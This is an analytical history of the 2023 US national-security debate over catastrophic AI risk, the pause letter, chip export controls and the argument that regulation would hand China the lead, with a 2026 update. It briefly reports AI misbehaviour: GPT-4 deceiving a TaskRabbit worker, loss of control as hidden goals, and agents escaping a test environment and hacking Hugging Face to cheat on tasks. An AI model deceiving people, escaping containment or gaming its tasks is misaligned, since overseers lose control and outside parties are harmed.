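# Catastrophic AI risk and competition with China in the American national-security debate of 2023

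## The analysts, the technology and the policies in place at the start of 2023

In 2023, American defense and foreign-policy analysts worried that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass harm through weapons that AI helps people build, through accidents, or through people losing control of AI systems. They also worried that China would overtake the United States in a technology on which military and economic power might come to depend. It was hard to act on both worries, because the risk of catastrophe was a reason to slow down or regulate the companies building the most advanced systems, while competition with China seemed, at least at first, to be a reason to leave them alone.

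Many people feared both the risks of AI and falling behind China. Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired a subcommittee on cybersecurity, told a hearing in April 2023 that the Pentagon had to adopt key technologies faster than its adversaries, and added that "the applications deployed must be more secure and trusted", as Klare and Rostampour (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI*. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, reduced the problem to two unknowns: how much regulation would help compared with how much innovation it would hold back, and whether the American lead over China was big enough to absorb that loss. People in the debate usually measured the lead as the number of months by which the best American models were ahead of the best Chinese ones.

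### The analysts and their institutions

Most of the writing came from a handful of institutes with overlapping staff and, to a surprising degree, one donor.

Jason Matheny's career connects several of the institutions in this debate. According to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), his official profile, he ran the research agency of the US intelligence community, and in 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress on AI and defense. He then became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. After that he led White House policy on technology and national security, and in July 2022 he became president of RAND, a large nonprofit research organization. Before these jobs, he studied risks to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute,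 according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs and that concentrates on global catastrophes, paid for CSET's launch with a $55 million grant in January 2019. It listed the grant under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". CSET describes its work more neutrally, as analysis of new technologies and their effect on security. It later put its total funding at more than $100 million. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, according to Transformer, a publication whose main funder is also Open Philanthropy. The grant's heading is weak evidence of what analysts went on to conclude, but the funding helps explain why Washington already had security specialists working on AI risk when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

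Three months before ChatGPT's release, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank in Washington, announced a project on "AI safety and stability" with funding from Open Philanthropy (CNAS, 2022). Its agenda included preventing catastrophic AI failures, improving how the Pentagon checks its systems, and "compute governance", which means using control over computing power to influence who builds what. Paul Scharre, the center's director of studies, called the technology "powerful but brittle", which is more a military concern about equipment failing in the field than a philosophical one. The project is now called *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, and CNAS's description of it opens with the competition between the United States and China.

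Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the Commission, with former deputy defense secretary Robert Work as co-chair and Yll Bajraktari as executive director. In its 2021 report, the Commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on the export of chip-making equipment. When its mandate ended, all three men moved to a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt launched in October 2021. SCSP modeled itself on a Cold War study group that Henry Kissinger had led in the 1950s, and its stated purpose was American competitiveness (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2021). Bajraktari told senators in autumn 2023 that SCSP was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the Commission (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*).

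The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British organization, was also a partner in some of the writing. It began in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. It studies the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security, and its alumni have gone to CSET, RAND and the AI companies. Markus Anderljung, a GovAI researcher, was also affiliated with CNAS. In July 2023 he and 23 others, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published the year's most detailed proposal for regulating advanced models.

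### Catastrophic risk, frontier models and compute

The fullest catalogue of the dangers came from outside the defense world, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue AIs". The race is better understood as a pressure that makes the other three dangers worse, since it pushes companies and armies to use systems they have not made safe.

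The standard example for **weapons** dates from 2022, when researchers took an AI system for finding non-toxic drug molecules and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Somebody would still have had to make the substances. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), a newsletter that went to 25,000 readers, wrongly called the molecules "pathogens". Hendrycks and his co-authors worried more about engineered diseases, because a pathogen spreads by itself, and they expected AI assistants to give many more people the skill to make one.

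For **accidents**, they imagined militaries automating their weapons and cyberattacks, and an error setting off an exchange that escalates before any human can step in. Nothing like this had happened, so they argued by analogy to Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, all failures by organizations with strong reasons to be careful.

**Loss of control** means that a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and perhaps hides this from them. The closest thing to an example in 2023 came from OpenAI's document on the risks of GPT-4, its newest model. It reported that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, after people prompted it to. This is evidence that the model could deceive people, but much weaker evidence that it would do so unprompted.

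Catastrophic risk is a broader term than existential risk. Hendrycks and colleagues define an existential risk as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, through extinction or a permanent dystopia. A chemical attack that killed a hundred thousand people would be catastrophic but far from existential, and a defense analyst could worry about one without any view on whether AI will become more intelligent than humans.

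A *frontier model* is an AI model at or beyond the abilities of the most advanced models of its time. Policy writers often added danger to the definition. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined it as a highly capable foundation model that "could" have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous abilities were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, causing catastrophic harm by cyberattack, and evading human control. They wrote "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a law. It also excludes the drug-discovery system, which did one narrow task, so their proposal would not have covered the kind of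 model behind the best-known evidence for AI-assisted weapons.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and it comes from specialized chips. As a first way to identify frontier models, Anderljung and his co-authors suggested looking for those that had used some very large amount of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) later gave four reasons why compute appeals to governments. Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to ship chips, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. Officials can count and verify computing power. A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips, such as design, fabrication and production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

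### GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document on the model's risks and the company's efforts to limit them. One of the risks it listed was competition, which Akhil summarized as states and companies rushing to build their own models and neglecting safety.

Within weeks the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, called for a halt in its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter is dated 22 March but reached the press on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures. The total eventually passed 31,000.

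The letter called on AI laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Research on smaller systems and the use of existing ones could continue. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also asked for new regulators, liability for harm, and the tracking of "large pools of computational capability".

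The Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause does not mention China. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published two days after the letter, addressed whether other countries would catch up. It answered that nobody "wins" by building uncontrollable systems, and that six months was too short to catch up anyway. This may well have been right, but the institute gave no estimate of the lead to support it, and witnesses at a Senate hearing that April went straight to what rivals would do during a pause.

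The second public warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside other ...". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement's brevity, possibly by design, allowed people who disagreed about remedies to sign it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the organizers' stated aim of making severe risks easier to talk about. Signing did not commit executives to stop training larger models, and several continued to do so.

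### The chip controls of October 2022

The American government had already acted on AI and China before any of this. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced two rules. The main one is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The other dealt with foreign governments that block American inspectors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the announcement, summarizes the main rule in nine measures, which worked at several points in the supply chain:

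- **Chips.** Exporters needed a license to send China certain high-performance computing chips and computers that contain them, as well as goods for Chinese supercomputers. The rule also reached some products that foreign companies make with American technology.
- **Chip-making equipment.** Sellers needed a license to supply Chinese factories that make logic chips (which do the calculating) at 16 or 14 nanometers or below with non-planar transistors, DRAM memory at 18 nanometers half-pitch or less, or NAND storage chips with 128 layers or more. For Chinese-owned factories, the department would presume denial. It would judge foreign-owned ones case by case.
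- **People.** Americans needed a license to help such factories develop or produce chips.

The measures took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. A temporary license let some manufacturing for customers outside China continue.

The rule did not cover AI models. None of the nine measures mentions model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, although Transformer mistakenly lists them among the controlled items. Under this rule, a Chinese developer could still download any model that an American company published.

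Officials justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China used these chips and computers to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the department linked the controls at a briefing on 13 October to the goal of President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The announcement contains nothing about AI accidents or loss of control.

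### How real the analysts thought the risk was

Opinion ranged from near-certainty of danger to impatience with the subject. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in a press release in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and its *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that 42 percent of chief executives at a Yale summit agreed that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. These polls are weak evidence about the risk itself, because chief executives are generally not AI experts and the Center, which campaigns on the danger, chose which polls to cite.

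The people who studied the models made more careful claims. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that the models then in use did not yet appear to have the dangerous abilities that concerned them. They argued that because developers could not predict when such abilities would arise, regulators should assume that the next generation might have them. Hendrycks and his co-authors also acknowledged that existing systems could not yet contribute to every danger on their list.

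Matt O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with a technical background in machine learning, thought that even this gave the subject too much attention. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) described the risks of AI as mostly "evolutionary", meaning new versions of old problems with privacy, fairness and unreliable software. He argued that the belief in a coming superintelligence, a system better than humans at virtually everything, extrapolated from one recent trend, in which more data and computing power had produced better models. He added that this trend could end, as others in machine learning had, if data ran out or investors lost patience with rising costs. The models still made up basic facts and handled unfamiliar situations badly, and many computer scientists thought that provably reliable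 systems would need a different approach.

He worried that a belief in imminent superintelligence could push Washington toward harsher chip restrictions on China than the benefits justified, although he thought the Biden administration had balanced them carefully so far. The same belief could also lead to licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training advanced models. He expected licensing to hurt small companies and open-source projects, and so American competitiveness. He also noted that the safety commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in July applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did little to constrain the products the companies were already selling.

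The technical half of O'Shaughnessy's argument has aged poorly. Models kept improving, and CNAS now describes the best of them as close to surpassing human experts in mathematics, coding and science. The policy half does not depend on that forecast, since a reader can accept rapid progress and still think that licensing favors large companies. The bigger gap is that he focused on superintelligence, which matters mainly for loss of control. He did not discuss models that could help a terrorist make a pathogen without being better than humans at everything. Analysts on all sides kept talking past each other in this way. In a CNAS primer on AI and catastrophes published in June 2024, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers still described the debates as "confused and fragmented" (CNAS 2024).

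### Main events of 2023

- **29 March:** The pause letter reaches the press.
- **19 April:** A Senate Armed Services subcommittee questions witnesses on military AI and the proposed pause.
- **26 April:** House members introduce a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control.
- **16 May:** Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
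- **July:** Anderljung and his co-authors publish their proposal for regulating frontier models.
- **July:** The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies.
- **14 September:** Carnegie publishes O'Shaughnessy's essay.
- **Autumn:** Bajraktari submits his statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum.
- **October:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **November:** Britain hosts an international summit on AI safety.

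## The argument that slowing down would give China the lead

The slowdown argument is the claim that if the United States alone slows or restricts AI development, China gains the lead. Politicians began making it on the day the pause letter reached the press. Nobody laid it out step by step in 2023, but it can be put together from what a few people said that spring: Senator Mike Rounds, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and three witnesses at a Senate hearing, Jason Matheny of RAND, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Josh Lospinoso of Shift5. It has five premises:

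1. China would not stop if the United States did (Rounds, Lospinoso).
2. Nobody could verify an agreement under which both countries stopped (Matheny, and Rounds more tentatively).
3. The United States would not make good use of the time it gained (Matheny, Sankar).
4. The country that leads in AI sets the norms for how the world uses it (Sankar, Lospinoso, and to some extent Matheny).
5. Losing the lead to China is worse than the risk of going on (Rounds outright, Schmidt and Sankar by implication).

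If China would keep developing AI and nobody could verify a joint pause, any pause would in practice be an American one. If Washington would also waste the time, the pause would add very little safety and the United States would lose its lead. The conclusion also depends on the lead being short enough for a pause to erase, and analysts disagreed about that.

### Who made the argument in spring 2023

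Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, told Fox News on 29 March that unless the Chinese Communist Party was "prepared to show evidence" that it would pause too, the United States would be holding itself back for six months while China was not. He thought this could put the United States six months to a year behind. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on rival countries, and he wanted to hear what the signatories hoped to accomplish in six months. He called them "really bright people" and noted that the letter would let companies keep improving the systems they already had.

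Members of Congress disagreed about slowing down. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Fox News that unscrupulous actors and adversaries would simply continue developing AI. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, thought the industry should be cautious. So did JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, who said he was inclined to agree with people who knew computing better than anybody else.

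A week later, Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In the same interview he said that the warnings might be understated, since large language models behaved in ways nobody understood as they grew, and that companies could end up in a race to the bottom, releasing products without knowing what they were doing. He wanted the industry to write its own voluntary guidelines, because he thought too few people in government understood the technology for officials to do it well. That reason would apply even if China had no AI industry.

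The fullest exchange on this argument took place on 19 April 2023, before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The witnesses included Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with military customers, and Lospinoso, who ran Shift5, a cybersecurity firm that works on weapons systems. According to the transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Senator Rounds asked whether anyone could expect other countries to take a break, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while Congress worked on policy. He had already said that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead".

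Matheny replied first. He thought it "close to impossible" to broker an international pause that anyone could verify. Washington could not tell whether Beijing was keeping its word, he argued, though he did not claim that Beijing would refuse a pause. He was also unsure how the United States would use the time, and whether it could do so in a way that let democracies shape norms for AI. He wanted democracies to keep the lead, and he thought good guardrails at home would help them do so by winning over allies.

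Sankar asked what a pause would change "in five months and 29 days", other than letting the adversary gain ground. He suggested that norms might be the bigger issue. China had already said that generative models must display socialist characteristics and must not help anyone overthrow the state, and he did not want such a system to become the world's standard AI. Lospinoso called a pause impracticable. He said that adversaries would keep developing AI, and that the United States would lose its say on ethics and fall behind in cybersecurity and military uses.

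None of the speakers offered evidence about what Beijing would do if Washington proposed a joint pause. Their evidence was about ambition, such as China's published goal, which Matheny cited, of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. A government can want to lead in a technology and still agree to limits on it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Two of the three witnesses ran or helped to run companies that stood to gain from faster military adoption, and Sankar had asked in his opening statement for at least 5 percent of the budget to go to capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries". Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, but no witness was there to defend the letter.

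The premise about norms seems to me the weakest of the five, or at least the one that applies least well to the letter. Sankar feared that people around the world would come to use Chinese models. That depends on price, availability and quality across the whole market, and the letter would have left American companies free to sell GPT-4 and any less powerful model. They might have lost some customers during six months without a successor, but it is hard to see how that would have let Beijing set the world's norms.

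Sam Altman made a milder version of the argument in his Senate testimony that May. He proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models, and he warned that regulation could slow American industry so much that China or someone else made faster progress. He still supported regulation, but saw competition with China as a reason to design it carefully.

### Matheny's best reason for a pause

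Later in the hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt asked the witnesses what kept them up at night. Matheny said it was the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons for which there were no reliable defenses. He thought this would most likely happen through somebody stealing the models from the United States, or building them with American chips and chip-making equipment. He said the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories "need to get their cybersecurity together", so that adversaries would be less likely to steal what they were building.

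The transcript records technical problems at this point, and when the hearing resumed, Senator Joe Manchin moved on to data management. Nobody returned to the remark. TechTarget's news report on the hearing, *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S.*, includes Matheny's argument against a pause but omits the concession.

The argument that slowing down would give China the lead assumes that American advances stay in the United States. If Chinese spies can copy a finished model, then every more powerful model an American company trains may soon be a Chinese model too, and racing ahead helps both countries. This possibility deserves more attention than it got. A pause to fix security would have a specific purpose and would protect the lead. It would not require Beijing's agreement or inspections of Chinese data centers.

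Matheny said that the chance to secure models against theft was the best argument for a pause, but he did not say that it convinced him. A company can improve its security while it keeps training, and he wanted the Pentagon to write security requirements into its contracts, which would be a way to get that benefit without a pause. Stealing a model also doesn't give the thief the chips to run it for millions of users or the staff to build the next one. Lospinoso thought that guarding models gave only "a time advantage", since the knowledge would get out eventually, and that America's lasting advantage would be its data.

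### A pause, licensing and ordinary regulation

"There is not going to be a pause," Schmitt told the witnesses, adding that the only choice left was whether to lead. He then asked how the government could regulate AI, and all three had suggestions. Matheny had already called for a licensing regime covering models and compute, and at the end of the hearing he compared AI to a co-pilot in training that would need a pilot's license. Sankar said he would welcome regulation and wanted it built around red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find where it fails. Lospinoso thought regulation was needed, "unfortunately", because technical controls alone would not stop misuse.

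One can consistently oppose a pause while supporting licensing or ordinary regulation, because the premises that count against a pause mostly do not count against those policies. Licensing only makes developers wait for permission, and ordinary regulation, such as reporting duties, safety tests and security standards, lets companies keep working while they comply.

| Premise | Against a pause | Against licensing | Against ordinary regulation |
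|---|---|---|---|
| China would not stop | Applies in full if only the United States pauses | Applies as far as permission takes time | Barely applies, since development continues |
| Nobody could verify a joint stop | Applies to a joint pause | Does not apply, since American officials inspect American companies | Does not apply |
| The time would go to waste | Applies | Applies weakly, since the wait has a purpose and ends with a decision | Does not apply |
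| The leader sets the norms | Applies if the pause costs the lead | Counts for both sides | Counts in favor, since rules are one way to set norms |
| Losing the lead is worse than the risk | Applies | Depends on the length of the delay | Depends on the cost of complying |

Whether competition with China makes licensing or regulation a bad idea therefore depends on how much delay they would cause, which people rarely estimated in 2023. A later blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates were asking for would set the United States back perhaps 1 or 2 percent in the race, from a starting point of about ten times China's compute. The estimate is rough and comes from a blog sympathetic to AI safety, but anyone who thinks safety tests would hand China the lead should be able to say where it goes wrong.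 Licensing is harder to judge, since a permit could take a week or a year depending on how Congress wrote the law.

Sankar's own example also weakens the case against regulation. If Beijing was already telling its companies what their chatbots must and must not say, then rules were a burden on both sides of the race. (Censorship rules are different from safety rules, of course, but they cost engineers time all the same.)

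Others distinguished less carefully between the three policies. In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted by Transformer, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". Used this way, an argument about a six-month halt becomes an argument against nearly any rule, and it no longer depends on the premises about verification and wasted time.

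### What supporters of a pause answered

The pause letter had asked all key actors to stop, not just those in America. The campaign group PauseAI later made the point about China explicitly. In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, it said it was "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. It argued that China should want to sign if the treaty really bound everyone else.

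PauseAI's answer deals fairly well with the claim that China would not stop. Rounds had objected that China must first show evidence it would do the same, and a supporter of a treaty could accept that condition and look for the evidence. The answer is much weaker against the claim about verification. It assumes that the treaty would have sufficient enforcement mechanisms, and Matheny doubted that such mechanisms could exist.

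The two sides also made opposite assumptions about what could happen in six months. Sankar thought a pause of that length would give away the American advantage without making AI any safer. The Future of Life Institute thought it was enough time to write shared safety rules, but not enough for China to catch up. Either could be right, because writing rules and training models go at different speeds. But both positions depend on the size of the American lead, which neither Sankar nor the Institute estimated.

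### The argument in 2026

In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Neither company had an agreement with China when it paused. Later that year Anthropic also delayed the start of a large training run by six weeks and promised to try a 14-day wait before using new models for its own research.

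These pauses show that American companies will sometimes stop without waiting for Beijing, but they were too small to be a good test of how much ground stopping would lose to China. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model to estimate that the six-week delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. Lifland thought the model somewhat underestimated the delay. Even so, a delay this small could hardly lose the United States its lead, and it doesn't add much safety either.

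In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that each company "and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not name China. In effect, they accepted two premises of the argument against slowing down, that nobody will stop alone and that nobody can yet verify a joint slowdown, and treated both as problems to work on. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that they wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing down and had not called for a slowdown now.

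Critics answered much as Rounds had in 2023. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty*, published in the commentator's newsletter Dossier, predicted that China would sign a pacing agreement and not comply. It argued that the agreement would slow down "exactly one country" because AI gives off no gases for a satellite to detect. This is only partly right, since large training runs are hard to hide. But knowing that a data center is running reveals little about what it is training, and Matheny's doubt about verification still largely held in 2026.

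The premise about wasted time has changed the most. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument supports Sankar's answer for 2023 but contradicts it for 2026. Amodei is not a neutral judge, since the pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have applied to him, but his reason is specific and other researchers can check it. It does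 not answer Matheny's point, because a laboratory could have used six months in 2023 to protect its models from theft.

Amodei kept most of the old argument about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centers abroad. The last of his three steps was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic had also made the claim about norms, arguing in a paper on what competition with China might look like by 2028 that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape the rules.

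Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the essay a Cold War manual and said its real purpose was to contain Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. One newspaper's editorial line is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private, and within weeks the two governments had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But the newspaper's reaction points to a difficulty in Amodei's plan. The chip restrictions are meant to make it safe for America to slow down, but they also give China a reason to see the slowdown as a trick and refuse to join it.

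President Trump rejected the proposal the next day. According to Exame, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins AI wins. He stated the fifth premise and none of the other four. But his administration had been willing to hold back an American company's best products when it thought they were dangerous, whatever the effect on the race. In June, according to thezvi's *AI #173*, the White House used export controls to shut down two new Anthropic models after learning of a way around one model's safeguards, and both were still offline a week later.

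The national-security analysts who responded in September were more interested in how a slowdown could work than in repeating the warnings of 2023. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to help run the Treasury committee that screens foreign investment, thought an indefinite pause was impractical because people in the industry believed somebody would eventually build the technology anyway. He thought pacing was meant to add "just enough drag" for the guardrails to catch up. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he described Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would slow down only if sure the other would not take advantage. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks had just fallen on the news. So one of the obstacles he saw was competition inside the United States, which an American law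 could address without Beijing's help. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment on the same day, warned that most institutions, including governments, could not keep up with AI's progress.

By the end of November, Amodei was more explicit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposed instead that American law require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one.

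Lifland replied a day later that this was a good first step but far too little. He thought making advanced AI safe would take many years, and the American lead was much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown could not be enough. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thought America should resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback accepts much of what Rounds said in 2023, but Lifland would first offer China a joint slowdown and see whether it refused.

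## The argument that China was too far behind for regulation to matter

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a June article in the magazine Foreign Affairs, that Washington could regulate its AI companies without fear of China surging ahead. They estimated that Chinese large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. This challenged the assumption, made by people who said that caution would hand China the lead, that the American lead was small enough to lose.

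Helen Toner worked at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, while Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding were political scientists at Columbia and George Washington University, respectively. Ding followed the Chinese debate and published a weekly newsletter that translated Chinese writing on AI, as he explained in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk. He had held this view for years, and in 2019 he told Fortune that China's abilities were exaggerated (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). He may well have been right both times, but he reached his conclusion before the evidence of 2023 existed, so that evidence deserves a close look.

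In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" (*Foreign Affairs*, June 2023), Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding responded to Sam Altman, who had warned the Senate in May that regulation could slow American companies and let China move faster. They were also answering Eric Schmidt, who had claimed in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." They argued that Chinese models were years behind, that Chinese developers depended on American research and chips, and that Beijing restricted its AI companies far more than Washington did. They concluded that China could not take advantage even if new rules slowed American companies. They also doubted, more briefly, that rules would slow the companies at all.

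### The estimate of two or three years

The figure is an estimate based on conversations with Chinese AI researchers. Toner, Xiao and Ding did not name them or say how many they had asked. People inside a laboratory know better than outsiders what its models can do, but they may have reasons to sound pessimistic, such as wanting more funding.

Proponents of this argument cited Chinese projects that had received more praise than they deserved. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-sponsored laboratory, released WuDao 2.0 in summer 2021. Forbes reported enthusiastically that it had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3. But that total was inflated because it combined the parameters of several models. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a study for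 the Centre for the Governance of AI, reported that the collection's language model had 11 billion parameters, or 198 billion in a version that divides the work among many smaller expert networks, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. No paper clearly described the full system of 1.75 trillion parameters.

Baidu's Ernie Bot, China's intended rival to ChatGPT, also disappointed. Baidu launched it with prerecorded examples, and users found that it made mistakes in basic math and translation. These problems are good evidence that the product was overhyped but weaker evidence that China was years behind, since a company can fix a bad first release in a few months.

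The best objection in 2023 came from Ding and Xiao, who had helped make the argument. In the study, published two months earlier, they had written that the performance of top Chinese models was "not far behind" the best in the West. They had looked at 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. Several were larger than GPT-3, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, an English-language test. Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, had used slightly more compute than GPT-3.

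The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look. Ding and Xiao's sample ended in 2022, before GPT-4 came out. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, around 50 times the figure Ding and Xiao give for Yuan 1.0, the largest in their sample. Many of their comparisons were with GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May 2020. So a Chinese model could be about as good as GPT-3 and still be three years behind in June 2023. On that reading the estimate was plausible, but it measured how old the American equivalent was, not how long China would need to catch up.

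### American chips and American research

Toner, Xiao and Ding counted 17 Chinese models that used chips made by Nvidia, the California company that dominates the market, and only three built with Chinese chips. The table in Ding and Xiao's study broadly supports this count, but the 17 must include ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which Baidu trained partly on Huawei chips, and the table lists no chip maker for another six of the 26 models. The sample also includes both language models and image generators, and one entry is a tiny model trained in a few minutes on a single Nvidia chip.

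The count shows which kind of chip Chinese laboratories chose when they could buy either, but not how they would have managed without Nvidia. PanGu-α, which Huawei trained on its own chips, is better evidence of that. Its team stopped training early, after using about a fifth of GPT-3's compute, and Ding and Xiao think a shortage of computing power probably held the model back. In any case, Chinese groups could still legally rent time on the best American chips from Amazon or Microsoft in 2023.

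This dependence has since weakened. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Nvidia held 90 percent or more of the Chinese AI chip market before 2023, while Chinese chips had about 41 percent in 2025 (full testimony in Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Chan thought American export controls had slowed China in the near term and pushed it to build its own industry.

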